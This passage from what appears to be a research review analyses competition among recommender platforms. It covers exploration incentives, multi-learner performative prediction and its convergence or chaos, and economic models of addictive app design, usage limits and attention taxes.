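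5 × (γ − 1)/(γ + 1), where γ² = 1 + 8rα(1 − α)/(2α − 1)².

Here r is the discount rate, the rate at which later rewards lose value. At r = 1 the odds are about 1.8 to 1, a threshold of about 0.64. Suppose the platform is 70% sure of its guess about a user, who would like the niche content with probability 0.62 and the mass-market content with probability 0.70. The monopolist still offers her the niche content, which a myopic platform would never do, and about 16% of such users end up with it permanently.

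With a second platform, the user sees what both are offering at each moment and can switch freely. If one offers niche content when she would prefer mass-market content, she goes to the other, and the first platform gets neither revenue nor information. It can therefore explore only as far as she tolerates. If both offer mass-market content, they split her time equally, so each would rather serve niche content for as long as she accepts it. The threshold formula therefore stays the same, except that r is now the user's discount rate instead of the firm's.

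If her rate is 10 and the firms' is 1, the threshold rises from 0.64 to about 0.78, so a platform that is 70% sure now offers her the mass market. As her rate increases further, the threshold approaches the myopic 0.83. In this model, competition shifts firms from exploration towards exploitation because users are less patient than firms. If users were more patient than firms, competition would increase exploration.

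Cao and colleagues support their assumption that users are impatient with industry figures, including a 7% drop in conversions on shopping sites when pages load 100 milliseconds more slowly. This shows that people dislike waiting for a page, but it is weak evidence about whether they would accept some poor recommendations this week for better ones next month. They also predict that TikTok should have moved towards mainstream content when Facebook, Instagram and YouTube entered short video, but they don't test this.

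### Who gains from better learning

In the duopoly, the firms' choices maximize the user's utility, and she is always better off when both upgrade from myopic to forward-looking algorithms. Under a monopoly, the same upgrade can hurt an impatient user, because the firm experiments on her more than she would like. The favourable result for competition depends heavily on the assumption that a platform is paid when the user likes an item, which makes engagement and enjoyment the same thing. The model leaves out content that people consume but regret, like the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, and competition might look much worse if firms could profit from it.

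The upgrade may leave both firms worse off. Cao and colleagues simulated profits for several levels of patience. At one level, two myopic firms earn 2.99 each. If one upgrades, it earns 4.80 before the cost of upgrading, and its rival's profit drops to 1.75. If both upgrade, each earns 3.45 before that cost. If an upgrade costs 1, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma: each is better off upgrading whatever the other does, yet both end up with 2.45, less than they started with. Before the cost, a firm that upgrades alone gains about 1.8, of which 1.24 comes from its rival's profit. Economists call this part business stealing, a gain from drawing customers away from a rival that adds nothing to total profit.

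How much competition discourages exploration also depends on whether the user returns to benefit from it. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models users who arrive one at a time and each choose a firm once, so they gain nothing from what a firm learns by experimenting on them. When everyone picks the firm with the higher expected quality, each firm's best strategy in this theoretical model is a greedy algorithm that never deliberately explores, and users as a group fare poorly. Adding some users who choose at random makes better algorithms worthwhile again, because a firm can learn from these users without having to attract them first. In Cao and colleagues' model, the user returns and shares in the benefits of learning, so the platforms keep exploring unless she is completely myopic.

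### Putting the two halves together

Cao and colleagues assume that a user's preferences on one platform are unrelated to her preferences on the other, and that neither platform changes them. The model therefore cannot represent the chess viewer who picks up her taste on one app and takes it to three more. They suggest markets with more than two firms and preferences correlated across firms as subjects for later research.

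Changing tastes could alter the result about exploration. A platform keeps what it learns about a user to itself, but she still has the tastes it gave her when she uses a rival. If niche content both reveals and creates tastes, a firm that explores is like the service that cultivated a taste for documentaries, and its incentive to explore would weaken further. That incentive could instead grow if only that firm carries what the user comes to like. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that exploration may introduce people to things they come to like. If so, competition that cuts exploration would also give people fewer chances to acquire unusual tastes, though neither paper tests this.

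Nine searches found no model from 2025 or 2026 that combines multi-homing with changing tastes. The searches did not cover games between rival campaigns trying to control opinion, where such a model may exist. Recent papers tend to have one feature or the other. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), software acting for each user compares offers from several platforms, but the user's interests are fixed. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), people choose platforms partly by prediction quality and partly by loyalty or habit, and platforms' updates cannot change that loyalty. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) has opinions that change with what people watch, but only one recommender.

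*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) directly discusses the combination as a problem in simulating users of competing AI services. A simulation could draw a user's preferences afresh for each topic, or give her a persistent identity whose preferences evolve. The paper concludes that it "remains unclear" how to simulate either when she has several interchangeable services.

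## Several learners retraining on data they all change

The urn model gives each system a fixed strategy, and in Cao and colleagues' model nobody's tastes change. Real platforms keep retraining their recommenders on recent user behaviour, which their rivals' recommenders have also helped shape. The theory of performative prediction studies such loops, in which deploying a model changes the data that its owner later uses to retrain and judge it.

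### One learner

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a widely believed economic forecast would change the outcome it predicts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. A forecast can help make itself true, as when a platform predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. It can also make itself wrong, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it up.

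Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Let θ stand for all the adjustable numbers in a model. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that the firm will see once it deploys that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. If it isn't, a model that fits last month's data may fit next month's badly, and the usual response is to retrain:

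θ_(t+1) = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t).

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model. A different model might still have a lower loss on the data it would produce. The model with the lowest such loss is the performative optimum, and it is harder to find because the firm can't see what data a model produces until it deploys that model.

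Some problems have no stable point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the 2020 paper. A firm predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is off by 1 every time, while the optimal prediction, ½, is off by only ½. Similar sudden jumps are plausible in feeds, since a clip that scores just below the cutoff for the slate gets no views.

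Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which must be positive (strong convexity), β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit, and ε is the most that the data can change when the model changes by one unit. Under these conditions, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

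### Adding a second and a third learner

With several firms, the distribution map becomes D(θ1, …, θn), so each firm's data depend on every firm's model. A stable point is now a set of models, each the best fit to the data they jointly produce.

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Several platforms all predict the same quantity, the average number of minutes a day that people spend on chess clips across all their apps. Without recommendations it would be y0 = 6. A platform that predicts more interest in chess shows more of it, so each extra minute in platform i's prediction θ_i adds λ_i minutes of viewing:

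average viewing = y0 + λ1θ1 + … + λnθn.

Each platform retrains by setting its prediction to the latest average. Let every λ_i be 0.4 and every prediction start at 6.

| Platforms | Prediction after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 minutes (1.67 y0) |
| Two | 10.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 30 minutes (5 y0) |
| Three | 13.2 | 59.6 | 192.9 | Nowhere |

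With n platforms, the predictions settle at y0/(1 − 0.4n), provided that 0.4n is below 1. For three platforms the formula gives −30 minutes, which is impossible, and retraining moves the predictions away from that value. Any one of the three platforms would be stable on its own. A firm that varied its own model while its rivals' models stayed fixed would measure a feedback of 0.4 and correctly conclude that its own loop was stable, but the test would not show that the three together are unstable.

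Even in the stable cases, the platforms' combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. One platform alone raises viewing by 4 minutes, and two together raise it by 24. If an experiment removed either platform, viewing would fall by 20 minutes, so researchers would attribute 20 of the 24 minutes to that platform.

Viewing can't grow forever. Suppose people never watch more than two hours of chess a day. The three platforms' predictions then climb to 120 minutes and stay there, where all three are exactly right. This point is stable by the definition above, which means the firms have no reason to change their models, whether or not users are happy watching that much chess.

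### Stable points and Nash equilibria

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) models the problem of several learners as a game. Each player i picks a model x_i to minimize its average loss on data from D_i(x1, …, xn), a distribution that depends on every player's model and may differ from player to player. In one example, several mapping apps forecast travel times on the same roads, where traffic depends on the routes they all recommend.

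In a Nash equilibrium, no player could lower its loss by changing its model while the others kept theirs, counting the effect of the change on its own data. At a stable point, no player could lower its loss on the data as they stand. The difference shows up in the slope of player i's loss, which has two parts:

total slope = P_i + Q_i.

P_i is the effect of fitting the current data better or worse, and Q_i is the effect of changing the data. A stable point requires P_i = 0 for every player, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires P_i + Q_i = 0. Retraining ignores Q_i, so it can converge only to stable points, where a firm may still gain by shifting its users' preferences.

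In the chess example the two coincide as long as the platforms care only about squared error. Each prediction matches the average exactly, and no platform can do better than that. Now suppose that each firm also earns money from chess viewing and minimizes

squared error − 3 × average minutes watched.

A firm that retrains in the usual way takes viewing as given, so the extra term doesn't affect its choice and two firms still settle at 30 minutes. A firm that allows for its own influence will predict slightly too much chess, because a higher prediction leads it to show more chess. It raises its prediction until the added penalty for error equals the added gain, which happens when 2 × (excess) × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4, an excess of one minute. When both firms do this, each predicts 35 minutes and people watch 34, which is 4 more than before. With a single firm, the same excess raises viewing only from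 10 minutes to 10.67. The increase is six times as large with two firms because each firm responds to the viewing that the other has created.

### When retraining converges

Narang and colleagues' guarantee extends the one-learner theorem. They assume that the game has strong convexity of at least α when the data are held still (the exact condition is strong monotonicity, its equivalent for games), and that player i's slope changes by at most β_i per unit of change in its data. They also assume that a change of one unit in the combined models moves player i's data by at most γ_i. These combine into one number:

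ρ = √( Σ (β_iγ_i/α)² ).

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. In the chess example, ρ is 0.4n for n platforms, so it is below 1 with two platforms (0.8) but not with three (1.2).

Full retraining requires each firm to find the best fit every time. Narang and colleagues also analyse two methods that need less computation. In the repeated gradient method, each firm takes one small step down the slope of its loss per round. Their proof that this converges requires ρ below about 0.29. The stochastic version estimates the slope from a single observation, and it converges to any desired accuracy if ρ is below ½ and the firms periodically reduce their step size. The proofs require these conditions, but the methods may well work outside them.

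A Nash equilibrium is harder to reach. The paper's sufficient conditions include ρ below ½, which holds in the chess example with one platform but not with two. In an example about election forecasters, the firms' effects on one another's data must also be small relative to their effects on their own. The players must then learn how the data respond to their models. If they know nothing about this, they can try random variations of their models and observe the loss, but the number of rounds needed grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of parameters and ε is here the permitted squared error. If the data respond linearly and the players estimate that response as they go, the number grows with d/ε. For 1,000 parameters and an ε of 0.01, ignoring constants, the first method takes ten billion rounds and the second takes a hundred thousand. Platforms with huge models seem unlikely to play anything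 close to a Nash equilibrium.

Summarizing all the feedback in one number can give a false warning that retraining won't converge. Suppose that a large platform has an influence of 0.8 on chess viewing and a small one has 0.1. Total influence is 0.9, so retraining converges to 60 minutes, even though Narang and colleagues' ρ is 1.14. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) replaces the single number with a table called the reflexivity matrix. Each entry is the most that one firm's model can move another firm's best response, per unit of change. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each round as it passes among the firms. If the radius is below 1, retraining converges. The radius is 0.9 for the large and small platforms and 1.2 for three equal platforms.

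Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that no general guarantee is possible when the radius is above 1. They construct systems in which the losses of any learner that relies on local information grow in proportion to time, however it retrains. The result holds for on the order of 1/(radius − 1) rounds, or about five at a radius of 1.2. Because these systems are specially built, the result shows that retraining may fail when the radius is above 1, but some systems can still settle down.

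These results assume that the firms know their data distributions exactly. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, work out the sampling error when each firm retrains on a finite number of observations. Under Narang and colleagues' condition (ρ below 1) and some regularity assumptions, the estimated models are approximately normally distributed around the models that unlimited data would give. The error in each round includes errors carried over from all earlier rounds. For one chess platform, this eventually makes the standard error about 9% larger than that of a single round. The increase is about 37% for two platforms with independent samples, because errors also carry over from each platform to the other.

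Zhang and colleagues show that, in large samples and under their conditions, no regular estimator is more precise. They also estimate Nash equilibria by fitting a model of how each player's data respond and then computing the equilibrium from it. In principle, a regulator with access to every firm's data could use these results to put confidence intervals on where a group of recommenders was heading. But the theory for stable points applies only where ρ is below 1, so it gives no intervals for the three-platform case, where they would be most useful to a regulator.

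### From convergence to chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study a case in which retraining can fail in a more complicated way. Several agents, such as hedge funds forecasting a price, predict the same outcome y from the same features x:

y = (θ0 − λ1θ1 − … − λnθn)·x + noise.

Here θ_i is agent i's list of feature weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and λ_i is the agent's influence, which for a hedge fund might be its capital. Each agent's loss is squared error. The minus signs mean that higher predictions lead to lower outcomes. In this model the stable point also minimizes the agents' total loss.

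The agents learn by a rule called exponentiated gradient. In each round an agent multiplies every weight by

e^(−η × slope),

where the slope is the rate at which its loss would rise with that weight, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learning rate η sets how sharply it reacts. Piliouras and Yu prove that the agents converge to the stable point if all the learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, given some technical conditions on the features and the equilibria.

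For any fixed learning rate, however, enough total influence leads to chaos. The theorem assumes two features, a common learning rate, and a condition on how the features vary together. Once the total influence, the sum of the λ_i, passes some threshold, there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating again. One very large agent or many small ones can push the total past the threshold, and a lower learning rate only moves the threshold. The proof doesn't show that a typical starting point behaves this way.

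In the paper's simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. With a learning rate η of 0.05 and a total influence of 14, the update formula moves an agent from 0.2 to 0.998, then to 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and the agent never settles. The formula also implies that an agent near 0.7 will move back towards it only if η × (1 + total influence) is below about 0.48. At this learning rate, agents with an influence of 1 each would converge only if there were eight or fewer.

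The feedback for chess viewing has the opposite sign, because more recommendations lead to more viewing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both kinds of loop with hospital models. A prediction that a patient is likely to be readmitted can lead to follow-up care that keeps her out of hospital, which makes the prediction wrong. The loop is self-fulfilling when a prediction that she is likely to die leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, as it can.

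Smaller steps help only in self-negating loops. Suppose each firm moves a fraction η of the way from its current prediction to the latest average, and the firms' total influence is L. In a self-negating loop, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 1 − η(1 + L). At L = 3, full retraining overshoots and triples the distance, while a quarter-step lands exactly on the stable point. In a self-fulfilling loop, the multiplier is 1 + η(L − 1). If L is above 1, the multiplier is above 1 for every η, so with smaller steps the predictions still move away from the stable point, only more slowly. Piliouras and Yu's reassuring result about small learning rates therefore doesn't carry over to feeds that build the tastes they predict.

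Farina and Perdomo prove a much more general guarantee for a weaker kind of stability. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have done better on all the data that the mixture produced. Any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, reaches this stability however the population responds. The result extends to several players. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, a firm that retrains on all its past data, instead of only the latest, makes predictions that fluctuate less and less around ½.

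Finding a single stable model can be far harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that, once εβ/γ is above 1, the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient algorithm. But a stable mixture describes an average over time. The models in it can keep changing, and users would experience each in turn.

### When users divide among the learners

Everyone in the chess example uses every platform. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) assumes that people move towards whichever learner predicts best for them. The population consists of groups that each have a fixed distribution of data and can split their time among several learners. In each round, the groups shift towards learners with lower loss, and the learners retrain on data from their current users. For example, a platform that recommends badly to young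 people loses some of their time, so it has less data about them and gets worse at serving them. A rival that serves them slightly better attracts them and improves.

In this model, the total loss over all users never rises. It falls when a group moves to a learner that suits it better, or when a learner fits its current users better. The chess platforms have no such shared measure of progress, because a model that fits the latest data better also changes the data that every platform trains on next.

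Dean and colleagues prove that in almost every stable equilibrium each group uses only one learner, so specialization emerges without any firm planning it. In the exceptions, all the learners a group uses serve it equally well and as well as possible, and a tiny change in circumstances would upset the equilibrium.

It can still leave people badly served. Suppose two groups, each 45% of the population, are best served by predictions of 0 and 1, and the remaining 10% by a prediction of 5. With two learners, the average squared error is lowest, at 0.225, when one predicts ½ for the two large groups and the other predicts 5 for the small group. But if one learner starts with the first group and the other with the remaining two, their predictions stay at 0 and about 1.73, and no group wants to switch. The average error is then 1.31, nearly six times as high, and most of it falls on the small group.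 Dean and colleagues give a general version of this example in which the gap can be arbitrarily large.

More learners help on average. In one simulation, Dean and colleagues began with two learners and 50 groups of users and repeatedly split a learner in two. The total loss fell as the number of learners grew, but some groups ended up worse off. This is nearly the opposite of the chess example, where a third firm destroys stability. Competition works well in Dean and colleagues' model because users leave a bad service and their tastes stay the same.

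The prediction that each group will use one learner seems to conflict with the fact that a typical American adult uses three or four recommenders. The two are compatible if a "group" is a type of activity, so that the same person uses one app for music and another for news. Habit may also explain why people use several. Dean and colleagues mention a population that always gives 20% of its time to one learner, however good it is, but their results about specialization do not cover this case.

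### How far this carries to feeds

A feed's ranking model fits the theory quite well, since a firm that regularly refits an engagement predictor to recent clicks is doing something close to repeated retraining. The difference lies in what the firm does with the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss of a new model θ, deployed where an old model φ has been running, into two parts:

loss of θ on the data from φ + change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ).

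They call it learning when a platform reduces the first part and steering when it reduces the second. A platform can learn that a woman likes chess, or steer her towards chess because chess fans are easier to predict or more profitable.

Most of the results above concern learners that minimize prediction error without trying to steer the data. Narang and colleagues' framework also allows losses that don't measure error. In one of their examples, two ride-hailing firms set prices to maximize revenue. A recommender trained to maximize watch time resembles those firms more than it resembles a forecaster, and the Nash equilibrium among several such recommenders may be far from the stable point that retraining would reach.

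A firm could also steer without intending to. It might test two versions of its ranking on separate groups of users and keep the one with more watch time. Each version has been running on data it helped produce, so the comparison includes the Q_i that retraining ignores. Years of such tests could move the firm from the stable point towards the Nash equilibrium, even if each model only predicts clicks.

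A more basic difficulty is that the standard distribution map has no memory, so the same model produces the same data whenever a firm deploys it. Under this map, if all the chess platforms stopped recommending chess, viewing would return to 6 minutes at once. But people who have come to like chess would keep watching for a while. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to data that depend on the whole history of models, but most of the other results don't cover such data.

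If tastes changed slowly, the danger would also be harder to detect. Suppose that viewing closes only a tenth of the gap to its new level in each round. A firm that tested its influence over one round would then measure 0.04 instead of 0.4. The three firms' measurements would total 0.12, apparently far below the threshold of 1, although their long-run influence would still be 1.2. Viewing would keep growing, but more slowly. None of these papers estimates the long-run influence of real feeds on one another's data, so we can't tell from them whether the apps on a typical phone are closer to the two-platform case or the three-platform one.

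## Platforms that choose how addictive to be

The retraining platforms change what people watch as a by-product of predicting it. Firms also deliberately choose how addictive to make their apps, for example by deciding whether a feed ends or how often the app sends notifications. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models this choice when several platforms compete for one person's time. In the model, competition can help or harm that person, depending largely on how much time they have available.

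### Worse to join, harder to put down

Each platform k chooses its addictiveness, d_k, which is zero or more. A user who spends time a_k there gets utility u(a_k, d_k). A higher d_k lowers her utility from any given amount of time but raises her marginal utility, the amount each further minute adds. She therefore prefers to join less addictive platforms, but among those she has joined, she spends more time on the more addictive ones. Ichihashi and Kim have in mind features such as infinite scrolling and loot boxes, which give video-game players random virtual items.

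All the platforms choose their addictiveness at the same moment. The user sees what they chose, decides which platforms to join and divides her time among them. Her payoff is

sum of u(a_k, d_k) over the platforms she joins − C(total time),

where C is the cost of giving up other activities. Her total time can't exceed a limit A, and she gets 0 if she joins nothing. Platform k earns a_k, which stands for advertising revenue, or nothing if she stays away. In the basic version, addictive design costs the platform nothing.

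Ichihashi and Kim's graphs use u = 1 − e^(−(a − d)) and C = 0.5 × total time. The calculations below use the same functions and treat one unit of time as an hour a day. With this u, d is the time a user must spend on the service before it is worth anything to her. If d is 0.05, her first three minutes only bring her utility up to zero.

### Business stealing and the power to refuse

Suppose she has half an hour a day and joins two platforms. She would use the full half-hour even if neither were addictive, so neither can lengthen it. She divides it so that the last minute is worth the same on both, which with this u means that a1 − d1 = a2 − d2. Platform 1 therefore gets

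a1 = A/2 + (d1 − d2)/2.

If platform 1 raises its addictiveness, d1, by two minutes, it gains one minute of users' time and its rival loses one. The whole gain is business stealing, as was much of the gain from a better algorithm in Cao and colleagues' duopoly model. With K platforms and a fixed total time, each extra minute of addictiveness gains a platform 1 − 1/K of a minute, so the gain is zero for a sole platform and grows with the number of rivals.

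But a rival also makes it easier for her to refuse a bad service. With two platforms she can drop one and spend the whole half-hour on the other, so each can raise d only until she would be just as happy without it. In the half-hour example, this happens when

2(1 − e^(d − 0.25)) = 1 − e^(d − 0.5).

The left side is her utility from 15 minutes on each platform, and the right side is her utility from 30 minutes on one. Her cost of time is the same either way. The solution is d ≈ 0.05, or three minutes. Ichihashi and Kim prove that with two or more platforms there is exactly one equilibrium, in which all the platforms choose the same positive d and the user is indifferent about dropping any one of them.

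The user gets the same payoff from two platforms as from one of them alone, so she is better off than under monopoly only if the two rivals are less addictive than the monopolist would be.

### When scarce time makes competition harmful

Each cell of the table gives the platforms' addictiveness in minutes and then the user's payoff.

| Her time limit | One platform | Two rivals | Four rivals | Two platforms, one owner |
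|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0; 0.143 | 3.0; 0.112 | 0.6; 0.186 | 0; 0.192 |
| 1 hour | 18.4; 0 | 9.8; 0.072 | 2.1; 0.274 | 0; 0.287 |
| 2 hours | 18.4; 0 | 18.4; 0 | 7.3; 0.261 | 18.4; 0 |

If a user's time is limited to half an hour, a monopolist platform gets all of it without any addictive design. Adding a second platform lowers her payoff from 0.143 to 0.112 through business stealing, in which the platforms take her time from each other. If the limit is an hour, a monopolist can lengthen her use by being more addictive, and it does so until she is barely willing to join. In this case a second platform protects her, because she can leave a service that is that addictive.

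Ichihashi and Kim prove both results in general. The user is strictly better off with one platform if her limit is no more than the time she would choose to spend on a single, non-addictive service, which is 42 minutes here. She is at least as well off with two once her limit is high enough for a monopolist to take her whole payoff, which is an hour here. The theorem doesn't cover limits between those points, but in this example two platforms become better for her at about 49 minutes. Ichihashi and Kim also interpret the time limit more broadly as a measure of how far addictive features can lengthen people's total use. If those features mostly move time from one app to another, competition is more likely to do harm.

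The last two columns separate the number of services from the number of owners. Four rivals are less addictive than two, because each is easier to do without. With half an hour to spend, the user does better with four rivals than with a single platform. Putting two rivals under one owner also helps her, since the owner gains nothing by drawing her time from one of its platforms to the other. In Ichihashi and Kim's comparison, she must join both of the owner's platforms or neither. With half an hour to spend, she gives the owner the same 30 minutes that the rivals would have shared, and her payoff rises from 0.112 to 0.192. With these functions, she never does worse under the joint owner than with two rivals. That isn't a general result, because a joint owner may push harder than rivals would when the user has plenty of time. In the shared-cost example, where users couldn't leave a platform,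 the joint owner always pushed less.

The argument that monopoly is better for a user with half an hour also depends on which level of addictiveness the monopolist picks when several are equally profitable. It gets the same 30 minutes from any addictiveness up to about 13 minutes, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks the level that is best for the user. If it picked the worst of these levels, competition would help her even when time is scarce. If addictive design costs the firm anything, the levels are no longer equally profitable. If the cost is high enough, separate firms choose more addictiveness than a joint owner would, however much time the user has. They would then all earn more by agreeing on a cap, because each is paying for features whose effects on market share cancel out.

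The model leaves out network effects, the extra value a service has because other people use it. Someone whose friends are all on one app can't easily leave it, so real rivals may restrain one another less than the table indicates.

### Usage limits and subscriptions

A regulator could limit the time people spend on these services. In 2003, for example, Thailand barred young people from playing online games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Ichihashi and Kim treat such a rule as a cut in A. With only one platform, the rule can eliminate the platform's gain from addictive design. A user with two hours to spare gets a payoff of 0 from the monopolist, but a legal limit of 42 minutes removes that gain and raises her payoff to 0.153.

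When two platforms compete, a limit on the user's total time can't remove addictiveness, because the platforms still compete for shares of the time allowed. In the example, the best such limit is about 32 minutes, which leaves addictiveness at 3.4 minutes and gives the user a payoff of 0.113. A limit of 42 minutes on each app reduces addictiveness to zero, because a platform can't win any time beyond the limit, and raises her payoff to 0.307.

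Users wouldn't bring this about by setting limits on themselves. Each user is too small a part of the audience to affect how a platform designs its service, so in the model each chooses the highest limit available, even though all would be better off if everyone chose a lower one.

Subscriptions remove the motive for addictive design. If platforms earn only a fixed fee, each sets d to zero and charges the user what its service adds to her payoff. She can still end up worse off. With half an hour and two platforms, each charges 0.049 and she keeps 0.095, compared with 0.112 from the free, addictive versions. Extra time is worth more on an addictive service, so she gains more by dropping one platform and moving her time to the other, and addictive platforms have to leave her with more to keep her. Ichihashi and Kim prove this for two or more platforms when the user's total time is fixed and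 she loses nothing by spending it.

The result assumes that she really values every extra minute she spends on an addictive app. If the app's appeal is more like that of the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, which people keep eating even when they would rather stop, the subscription could easily be the better deal for her.

### What restraint costs a firm that acts alone

In the half-hour example, a platform that gave up addictive design while its rival kept it would retain the user but get 13.5 minutes of her time instead of 15. Losing 10% of its revenue is substantial for a firm that sells advertising, although neither firm would lose anything if both made the change together.

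Rivals can also increase the revenue a platform loses by being less addictive. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which a running score measures a user's interest in Instagram. Below 0, she stops using the app. From 0 up to 6, she opens it on 60% of days, and at 6 or above, which the paper calls addiction, she opens it on 90%. An item that earns Instagram 1 + i lowers her interest by i, where i ranges from −6 to 6. Instagram values revenue 5% less for each day of delay.

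Instagram gets a total of 12.4 if it keeps her interest at 0, and 12.1 if it gives up 6 on the first day to raise her interest to 6 and then holds it there. It therefore keeps her interest at 0.

Now suppose the competitors turn to more addictive content. If she skips a day on Instagram, she may get hooked elsewhere, so her chance of coming back the next day halves. Keeping her at 0 is now worth about 9.4 and raising her to 6 is worth about 10.7, so Instagram's best policy is to hook her. She ends up opening it on about 82% of days. Keeping her at 0, which used to be the most profitable policy, is now worth about 12% less than hooking her.

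The example can also be read more charitably. Elsewhere in the paper, the same score stands for satisfaction, and an app that finds it harder to win people back has reason to treat them better. In the Instagram case, Calvano and colleagues suggest that the firm might make its sacrifice by showing fewer ads. The mathematics is the same whether users are hooked or contented. The competitors also don't respond to Instagram's new policy, so the example covers one round of an arms race and not its outcome.

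A platform that restrains itself may lose users as well as usage time. *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) calculates how strictly a dominant platform can limit lying when a smaller rival sets no limit. In its numerical examples, a news source wants people to believe a claim that is true 20% of the time. When the claim is false, the source sometimes asserts it anyway. Its followers know how often it does this and stop trusting it if the rate exceeds 58%. Without any rules, the source lies at exactly that rate.

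If the dominant platform sets a lower maximum, the source can comply or move to the rival. There it can lie more, but it reaches only the followers who come along, and they have to weigh its news against the friends they would leave behind. The strictest limit it will accept is

(V/N − 0.2)/0.8,

where N is the number of people it reaches on the dominant platform and V is the largest number it could expect to convince on the rival. Let N be 100. If V is 36, the source will accept a maximum lying rate of 20%, and it will leave if the rule is any stricter. If V is below 20, the platform can forbid lying altogether. If V is 67 or more, no effective limit will keep the source.

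V tends to be small when people have many friends on the dominant platform, particularly in close-knit groups. The platforms best able to adopt strict rules are therefore those that people find hardest to leave. In Ichihashi and Kim's terms, these platforms also face the least risk of refusal if they make their feeds more addictive.

Sasaki and Langbort assume that people use one platform at a time. They acknowledge that if people could use both, the dominant platform might enforce any rule without losing them. But someone with limited time might still spend all of it on the platform she prefers, and the original result would then hold. People who divide their time among several apps probably fall between these two cases, so a strict platform would keep them as users but lose some of their time.

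### Taxing attention capture

A tax could make restraint cheaper for all the firms at once. The ideal rate for the tax that Belgroun and colleagues propose is

T = social marginal cost − private marginal cost,

with both costs measured at the amount of attention capture that is best for society. The private cost is what a platform spends to capture one more unit of attention, and the social cost is what that unit costs society as a whole. To set T, a government would have to put a price on poor sleep, depression, political polarization and an hour of someone's time. It would also have to subtract benefits to society, such as access to information. Belgroun and colleagues point out that many countries tax carbon even though the damage from emissions is hard to value, and they suggest using proxies here as well.

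One proxy, from Carnovale and Ramirez (2022), is the time a user spends above a threshold. A platform pays nothing for users who stay below the threshold and pays more the further they go beyond it. The rate depends on the revenue from the extra time, because that revenue is much easier to measure than the harm. Belgroun and colleagues would add a similar charge for notifications.

In Ichihashi and Kim's basic model, a flat 30% tax on revenue from every minute would leave addictiveness unchanged, because a platform that keeps 70% still wants as many minutes as it can get. The tax would reduce addictiveness only if making the app more addictive cost the platform money. A tax that took all revenue above a threshold would work more like the limit of 42 minutes per app. But no single threshold would suit everyone, because 42 minutes suits someone with plenty of time, while someone who divides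 half an hour between two apps would need a threshold of 15 minutes.

Setting a separate threshold for each platform also misses heavy use spread over several. If the threshold were an hour a day, a person who spent 50 minutes on each of four apps would generate no tax, despite 3 hours and 20 minutes of total use. A firm could exploit this by splitting its app into several. Belgroun and colleagues discuss a similar tactic for avoiding taxes that apply only above a certain number of users, though they add that moving between apps might give people a natural stopping point. Limiting the tax to very large platforms would spare small firms the cost, but it would also exempt small apps that use the most manipulative techniques. Platforms might also pass part of the tax on to advertisers, depending on how each side responds to the price.

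The American taxes that come closest to this idea charge by the user. Chicago charges social media firms 50 cents a month for each active user beyond the first 100,000. Bandy (2026), in *Chicago's Amusement Tax Asks Big Tech to Start Paying Its Fair Share*, puts this at roughly 2% of Facebook's revenue per user. Illinois has passed a state-wide fee of up to 50 cents per user for the largest platforms, according to Legal Newsline's *‘Half-baked’ IL social media tax poised to tee up court challenges*. An industry group has since sued to overturn it, as Talwani (2026) reported in *Lawsuits Challenge New Ill. Taxes On Digital Ads, Social Media*. Under either scheme, an app owes nothing more if its users spend twice as long on it, so these taxes may raise money but give firms no reason to capture less attention.

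### A rational user, and one with habits

In the basic model, a user can be harmed even though nobody manipulates her or shifts her preferences. She sees how addictive every service is before she joins, her tastes never change and her payoff never falls below zero. But if she has half an hour to spend and there are two rival services, she would be better off if both were less addictive. Neither would lose any revenue if both changed, yet neither will change alone. Her good judgement doesn't help, because she can only choose among the services that exist.

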